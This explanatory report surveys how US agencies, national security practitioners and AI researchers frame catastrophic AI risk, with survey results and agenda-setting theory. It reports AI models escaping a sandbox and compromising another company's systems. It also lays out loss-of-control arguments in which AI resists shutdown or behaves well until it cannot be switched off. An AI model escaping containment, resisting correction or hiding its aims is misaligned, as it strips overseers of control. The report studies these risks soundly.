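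In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers would call this at least a limited loss of control, but any case the FTC brought over such an event would have to fit the commission's statute, under a legal category that does not closely describe what happened. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, notes that the FTC's investigation began before this disclosure, so the breach did not cause it.

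The statute prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Advertising strong safeguards while knowing that they failed might qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A public interest law group used the same vocabulary when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and accused the company of an "unfair business practice".

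The word "likely" makes this law hard to use against catastrophic risk, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe think it is improbable but would be enormous. In a 2016 case about data security at LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC said an injury could count as likely if its probability was low but its potential size was large. A federal appeals court doubted that reading when it put the FTC's order on hold, and later threw out the order for a different reason. The FTC could therefore punish a company for misleading customers about an incident much more easily than for building a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

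The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious of the warnings themselves. Walker reports that Ferguson thinks AI companies are trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. Protecting competition is half of the commission's mandate, so it has good reason to look for a commercial motive when market leaders ask for regulation, but finding one would not establish whether the danger is real.

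### Sixty-three federal documents

These cases suggest that an agency's mandate shapes how it frames AI, but three agencies are a small sample. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied federal AI policy more systematically. He used the 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the government had collected on AI.gov, leaving out one duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI. Most came from executive agencies. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, frames and events they mentioned.

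Schiff studied which events officials used to explain why AI needed attention. He used the multiple streams framework, which calls these focusing events. He sorted them into "traditional" events, which fit a policy of promoting innovation, and "transformative" events, which draw attention to social harm. When he weighted the documents equally, nearly 96% of the mentions were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and ten mentioned at least one scandal, disaster or protest. Newspapers had reported wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but few of these incidents appeared in the documents.

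The 96% is roughly the share of events that were economic, military or technical, but the traditional category also included victories at games such as chess and Go, and expressions of concern by experts. A warning about superintelligence from the physicist Stephen Hawking or the entrepreneur Elon Musk would therefore have counted as traditional, so the percentage alone can't show that officials ignored such warnings. Schiff separately observes that these concerns were "hardly present", although the media had given them a lot of attention, which is better evidence that officials ignored them.

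AGI also came up rarely. Schiff dropped policy problems that averaged less than one mention per document (fewer than 63 mentions overall), including AGI. The sixteen problems he kept had 4,689 mentions in total. Officials may not have seen AGI as their responsibility. The low count does not show that they considered it and dismissed it as science fiction, since misinformation and monopolies also fell below the cutoff.

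The documents did discuss ethics, more than one might expect from the figures on events. Counting every document that used a frame at least once gives a different picture from counting which frame each document used most:

| Frame | Documents that use it at all | Documents in which it is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Ethical language was common in introductions and mission statements but less common in the sections that proposed solutions. Officials often used it to build public trust in AI so that people would adopt it. The problem they cited most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. Four solutions made up 53% of those proposed: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and a larger skilled workforce.

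Schiff offers three explanations. The first is that policymakers found some remedies unacceptable. Retraining workers fits American views about technology and markets, while redistributive taxes and strict precautionary rules do not. The second is technical feasibility. Officials could imagine an engineering standard for privacy, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that it was unclear how to put broader ethical considerations into standards, or whether the science was ready.

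Schiff's third explanation is the agencies' own norms and powers. Government-wide documents made broad ethical commitments, which individual agencies narrowed when they applied them. NHTSA was comfortable addressing vehicle safety and cybersecurity but not inequality, and the military dealt with civilian casualties and whether operators could trust their weapons. Schiff describes his evidence for this explanation as tentative. He also found that parts of the military were unusually active in writing about ethics, so a narrow mandate doesn't necessarily make officials indifferent to it.

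The third explanation has some support from the Department of Homeland Security, which considered AI as a possible cause of catastrophe when it had a mandate to assess such risks. That mandate came from the 2022 law that defined global catastrophic risk, which did not name AI in its list of examples. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the department, and its 2024 report covered AI along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. However, ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before the law passed, and the attention it drew might have led the assessment to include AI under any mandate.

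Schiff coded the documents alone, so the study has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him, though he recoded some of them to check his consistency. The documents vary widely in length and purpose, and the period he studied ended two years before ChatGPT was released. They exclude congressional hearings, private meetings and lobbying, and may not reveal what their writers believed. Schiff's three explanations are only suggestive about extinction, because he was studying social ethics in general.

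### The White House and superintelligence

In October 2016, a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described how machines might design still more intelligent machines until people could no longer understand or control them, and it named human extinction as the worst outcome. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that AGI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

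Its reasoning was that the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: address AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems, fund long-term research, and watch for signs that progress was speeding up. This was defensible if AGI was decades away, because working on existing failures would build the skills needed to handle later ones. But if the dangerous systems arrive within a few years, there may be no time to build those skills, and measures that only make sense for very capable systems, such as testing them before release, can't wait.

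President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how the companies protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. The order defined the models it was concerned with by three examples of serious danger: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Seven years earlier, the White House had advised against letting the third danger, loss of control, influence policy.

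Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The reporting rule was therefore lawful only if the danger was a matter of national security. The order required companies to report on dangerous models but did not forbid them to build or release any. Most of the order dealt with other matters, including discrimination, consumer protection, jobs and the immigration of skilled workers.

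The administration also set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. In a memorandum that October, the president asked the institute to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

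President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later signed one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the voluntary testing but was instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. The examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not the autonomous behaviour included in the 2024 memorandum.

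Federal policy continued to address catastrophic risk after dropping the word "safety". The dangers that remained on the list are mostly forms of misuse, and a successful biological attack could be catastrophic. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It presented this research as a way to make AI usable in defence and other work where lives are at stake, since unpredictable systems are hard to use there. Researchers who fear losing control of AI might want the same research for a different reason.

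Events in 2026 drew the administration further towards security. In July it was "grappling with how to balance competition and cybersecurity" (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). On 29 September leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own development of AI. Trump compared it to a constitution, though Walker points out that the rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. The pledge fits the largely hands-off approach that Walker says the government had taken until then. Trump officials had come to accept part of the Biden order's account of the problem, but they preferred voluntary measures.

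### What national security practitioners think

Officials answering an anonymous survey don't have to follow their administration's line, as they do in official documents and speeches. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work or have worked in American national security. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, former senior National Security Council staff, and people still in government. The Forecasting Research Institute was a partner, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey financially.

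The main results, from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026):

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Best guess for the arrival of AGI (median) | 2032 |
| Misuse by adversaries is among the top three AI threats to U.S. security | 72% |
| AI will operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within 10 years | 33% |
| The chance that AI causes a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050 is 5% or more | 40% |
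| The risk of an AI catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept for keeping U.S. leadership in AI | 61% |
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |

These people worried most about misuse, as one might expect from their profession. But a third expected permanent loss of control within a decade, which does not fit the view that security officials see AI only as a race with China. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents (61% minus 40%) put the chance of catastrophe below 5% and still thought it had reached or passed their limit for acceptable risk. They disagreed with the government's policy about how much risk to accept, not about whether disaster was probable.

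These percentages may not represent the views of the national security establishment. The institute sought out people with experience of AI, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, so the sample probably overrepresents those who take the technology seriously. The funder also has a known position, although that doesn't make the answers wrong. Some results come from very few people. Only 25 experts completed the section on biological and chemical weapons, in which 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons within three years.

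The survey's lead author overstated its results at the launch event, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). In the published figures, one third of respondents expected this.

The Pentagon's public position was very different. On 10 September 2026, eight days after the institute released its survey, Emil Michael told a defence industry conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed this reaction to "fear of data centers, fear of change". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, had warned that week that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael thought that the free market, industry cooperation and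 engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

Michael does not necessarily speak for the people who work under him, or for the survey's respondents, many of whom had left government. He was in charge of speeding up the military's adoption of AI, and his department was in court against the company that Coxon had worked for. Either would give him a reason to dismiss the warning in public, whatever he believed. The respondents had no policy to defend, and their answers were anonymous. They had finished the survey before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which the lead author thought would have influenced the results.

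Michael considered advanced AI dangerous in enemy hands, though he rejected the extinction risk. Earlier in 2026 he had said he was concerned that companies were releasing "cyber weapons", including Anthropic's model Mythos, and said they had an obligation to safeguard them, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. The Defense Department exists to deal with dangers such as weapons an enemy might use, and 72% of the survey's respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three concerns.

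## How do AI researchers and lab staff describe catastrophic risk?

Researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone, or leave people permanently powerless, usually argue that people will lose control of it. Their argument has four premises: people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, the systems will have goals that differ from people's, those goals will give the systems reasons to resist correction, and human oversight will fail to stop them. Each premise has critics within the field. Other researchers worry more about what people will do with AI, or about damage that builds up slowly.

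### The loss-of-control argument

The argument for catastrophic risk starts from capability. A machine that is worse than people at planning, programming and persuading can still cause harm, but people could probably outwit it. The leading companies say they want to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The main objection is that current methods will not get them there. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

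Such opinions quickly become outdated. Researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 to show its AI's progress. Researchers clearly underestimated how soon AI would be able to prove theorems, although that is not the same as achieving AGI.

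The premise about goals relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine care about people. The thesis shows only that a dangerous combination is possible. Researchers argue that it is likely because, in training, developers reward behaviour they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to pursue the stand-in. Stuart Russell summarises the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

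Many experts reply that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. In Field's survey, 37% agreed with this, and one respondent wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". But the argument doesn't require desires or consciousness, only that a system reliably steers towards some outcome, as an agent does when it works through a long task. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the orthogonality thesis itself, arguing that a machine with enough general intelligence to outdo people at everything could also reflect on whether its goal was worth pursuing. Such a machine could do this, but it might still keep its goal.

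The usual explanation for why a machine would resist correction is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). A machine can rarely achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and it can usually achieve more with more resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might turn it off and because it can use the atoms in their bodies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in a blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He thought a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" was more probable than a malevolent one, and that it could wipe people out while pursuing another goal.

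The paperclip machine pursues one goal without limit. Critics doubt that real systems will, because a trained system may have many weak goals or may learn to accept correction as part of its job. Researchers in Field's survey were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power.

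Finally, people would have to fail to stop the machine. The simplest objection is that we can always turn it off, and 35% of Field's experts agreed. The usual reply is that a capable system would expect this and behave well until nobody could switch it off, or until so many businesses depended on it that nobody wanted to. Competition could also make people slower to intervene, since a company that pauses to investigate a suspicious result may lose its lead. Critics also expect smaller accidents to provoke a response before a fatal one. The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both sides, because OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, but people discovered the breach and it was far from a catastrophe.

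The argument needs all four premises, so small disagreements about each can add up to very different estimates. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at a 24% chance of disaster. Someone who gives each 40% arrives at less than 3%. The calculation can favour sceptics unfairly, because almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps.

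### Catastrophic misuse

People can fear catastrophic misuse without believing that machines will ever have goals. A few people have wanted to kill very large numbers of others, and most of them lacked the skill. An AI system that gives expert help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid would supply some of that skill. If millions of people can use the system, a single successful attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics answer that a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and laboratory experience, that instructions were never the hardest part, and that defenders can use AI too.

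*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository. For each category in which they had expertise, the experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. Their estimates for the category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm averaged 21.0%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 26.8% picked this category, more than any other.

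The 21.0% estimate covers states that build autonomous weapons as well as terrorists with pathogens. Legislators and the Pentagon were discussing autonomous weapons long before ChatGPT. A separate category, AI with dangerous capabilities, got 21.5% and covers harm from misuse, misaligned goals or accidents. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category, so adding the two percentages would count some disasters twice.

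### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In the paperclip story, the catastrophe is sudden. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or does damage from which humanity can't recover. The philosopher Toby Ord specifies that he means "a single decisive event", not several events whose combined effect is bad.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken the systems that a society needs to recover from shocks. For example, deepfakes might reduce trust in elections and news, while automated fraud weakens banks and job losses increase political conflict. None of these would end civilisation on its own, but they could make one another worse until a shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a cyberattack on the electricity supply, causes an irreversible collapse.

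If Kasirzadeh is right, the usual division between existential and social risks is misleading. Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru because hers were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, the harms that concern Gebru could help cause an existential catastrophe. The state committees that wrote about misinformation and discrimination, but never mentioned an AI system with its own goals, would then have been discussing one route to catastrophe, though probably without seeing it that way.

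The weak point in Kasirzadeh's theory is the step from serious harm to irreversible collapse. Societies can repair damage, and many have survived wars and depressions that seem worse than the individual harms on Kasirzadeh's list. The theory needs a threshold beyond which repair fails, but Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating such thresholds to other work. Without one, almost any social harm could count as contributing to existential risk. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues avoid this problem because their argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. In their account, the economy, culture and government each come to depend less on people, who end up with little influence over any of them.

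Some researchers hold the gradual view without using these terms. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated an 18.0% chance that the concentration of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits would cause a catastrophe by 2030, only a few points below their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks.

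### What the surveys found

Four research teams have asked large or varied groups of experts about these dangers:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 authors at two leading AI conferences | 17% | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
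| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at five conferences and one journal | 15% | The same, with one more version | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% by the team's count | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 people with training or experience in machine learning | About 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
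| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 specialists in AI harms | 20% of those the team could track | The chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

Grace and colleagues work with AI Impacts, a research group that began the series in 2016. It ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answered critics in late 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". In 2023 the team randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

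| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI got a higher median than AI causing extinction in any way, which includes loss of control. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The results suggest that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but not that the profession has a reliable estimate of it.

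The same people were hopeful overall. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most (55%) thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

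In Field's survey, 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Some respondents evidently hold both views, which are consistent because a small chance of catastrophe may deserve attention and still get too much newspaper coverage.

Few of Field's experts knew the theory behind the warnings. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, the figures were 23% and 58%. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Field suggests that some scepticism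 comes from unfamiliarity with the research, though causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave participants short texts about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), let AI researchers answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 who responded, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. The UCL team concludes that public debate exaggerates how much AI researchers care about existential risk.

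The 3.4% covers only answers about existential risk. A further 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears and 1.0% about disempowerment. All five categories add up to 12.0%, though the share of people is somewhat lower if some answers fell into more than one category. Even so, most researchers named something else. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. We therefore can't tell from the misuse and malicious use categories how many researchers feared a biological weapon and how many were thinking of fraud or careless employers.

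The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study seem much more alarmed, but the study defined "catastrophic" broadly. More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy would each qualify. In a scenario where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: weapons, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Misaligned AI dropped to 9%. Some of these risks are also ordinary political concerns, so an expert who fears catastrophe may be thinking about employment, as a legislator might.

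Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes will happen. The 18 percentages don't imply that this is almost certain, because many of the catastrophes would probably happen together or not at all.

### Why the results differ

A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% but write "misinformation" when asked for one worry, because they believe AI-generated lies are already damaging elections. That researcher would count towards the 5% median in one survey and against existential risk in the other. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about eleven scenarios. The spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe from an AI system with badly set goals came seventh.

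Estimates also depend on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's answers, from May and June 2026, to questions about two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The lower threshold resembles the one in California's Senate Bill 53, so quoting the 62% as the experts' estimate of "catastrophic risk" could be correct under state law and still badly mislead a listener who takes the term to mean the end of civilisation.

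Who answers a survey can affect its results even more than the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked attendees of a Harvard event on existential risk a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The attendees were self-selected, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

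Saeri and colleagues recruited people who study or manage AI harms, including some who nominated themselves, and each person rated only the risks they knew about. This gets informed answers, but people who have spent years on one danger are more likely than others to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

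The UCL survey also has a selection problem. Its 7.6% response rate matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, out of 99,516 invited, but the final data include only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Nobody knows whether the other 96% were more or less worried about extinction than those included. The UCL team offered no payment, while AI Impacts paid its respondents.

The best-known criticism concerns the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, an assumption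 not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, who works on machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had funding from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading existential risk.

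Grace has answered most of these points. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had no obvious reason to respond more often, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, though people who had barely considered the subject may have been guessing.

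Dietterich's objection to assuming that the machine would exist applies to only some of the questions. The item about extremely good and bad outcomes told people to make that assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question asked only about "future AI advances", and their medians were no lower. His wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because respondents did not have to explain their numbers or analyse the risk step by step, and asking about extinction makes people consider something they might never have raised. Grace replies that setting policy always requires guessing about the future. She also thinks it useful to know that AI researchers are not all confident of safety, since people had often assumed that they were.

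Grace also concedes that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. A headline that reports the 5% as the chance that AI kills everyone is therefore wrong, even if the survey is as careful as she says.

### Academics, laboratory staff and executives

None of these surveys isolates the staff of the companies that build the most advanced models. They have a category for industry, which includes people at banks and small software firms. With that limitation, academics and industry researchers look much alike. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was the same in both groups. Field's respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the large differences were between safety researchers and everyone else:

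| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |

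At most about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the study. People also choose to work on safety because they are worried, so the low scores in the last column are unsurprising. It is more interesting that the safety researchers were more confident than the others that current methods would lead to AGI, since the rest of their argument is much less urgent without that belief.

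People who disagree about much else have sometimes signed the same public statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 22-word sentence was easy to sign because it didn't explain how AI would cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and those three executives did not sign it.

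In the 2024 letter on the right to warn, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind blamed part of the danger from AI on their employers' secrecy. The executives' statement in 2023 had presented AI as a danger for the whole world to manage. The employees listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in extinction. They called on companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish staff who go public after those channels fail. Six signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees.

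Companies describe catastrophe more narrowly in their own policies than in either statement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability most closely: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind revised its framework that September to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Staff need these documents to decide when to add safeguards or delay a release, so the companies describe abilities that a team can test rather than outcomes it can't, such as extinction.

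Executives and well-known researchers have also given personal estimates of the probability of doom, which people in the field call p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Scientists' estimates range more widely, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026, several current and former lab employees gave figures from above 10% to 70%, though the 70% figure was conditional on three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

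These lists are less precise than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. People also define doom differently. The researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 46%, but in 2023 he used that number for the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

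Many researchers with no company to promote combine hope with a substantial fear of disaster, so an executive who believes in a risk of 10% or more and keeps building the technology isn't necessarily insincere or reckless. Researchers also disagree about whether slowing down is the answer. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one.

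## Why do some AI risks reach the legislative agenda and others not?

Legislators can act on only a small part of what people ask of them. In 2025, American state legislatures considered 1,136 AI bills and enacted 136, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies, according to a policy memo by the Institute for Family Studies (2026). Legislators in some states have at least introduced bills on catastrophic risk. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists worst-case catastrophes among lawmakers' concerns that year, alongside children's mental health and automated decisions.

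Long before Congress debated AI, political scientists had theories about which issues reach the legislative agenda. The best-known theories differ on whether a harm has to happen before legislators take it seriously.

### Problems, solutions and politics

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why some subjects came up constantly and others hardly ever did. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate "streams" of activity.

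In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government should address. A rising death rate or a focusing event such as a plane crash can have this effect. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must vote on it. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

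An issue is most likely to reach the agenda when somebody connects all three streams during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often connect the streams by framing the problem to suit a solution they already favour.

Several things helped Congress pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law on intimate images. Teenage victims had described what happened to them. Since 1998, copyright law had required websites to remove material after a complaint, so legislators had a remedy to copy. The first lady supported the bill, and hardly anyone wanted to vote against it.

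Loss of control is much harder to fit into Kingdon's scheme. It has never killed anyone, so there is no annual death toll to publish. Researchers can propose tests and reporting rules, but they have no standard for certifying that a very capable system is safe, so the policy stream has only part of a solution. And a politician who supports strict limits has to respond to accusations of helping China.

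A future harm can still reach the agenda, but multiple streams theory predicts that it will usually need a substitute for the missing disaster, such as a small accident, a frightening demonstration or a forecast that politicians trust. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and the same month a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. No asteroid had killed Americans, but telescopes already existed, the programme was cheap, and no industry stood to lose money from it. Limits on AI development, by contrast, would be expensive for some of the world's largest companies.

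Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, applied these ideas to catastrophic AI risk. They thought researchers had spent too much time on which policies would be ideal and too little on how a legislature would treat them. Their example of a focusing event was the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which was a "Sputnik moment", especially in China. The example is awkward for anyone worried about safety, because a government impressed by an AI system can respond by building a better one as easily as by addressing the risks.

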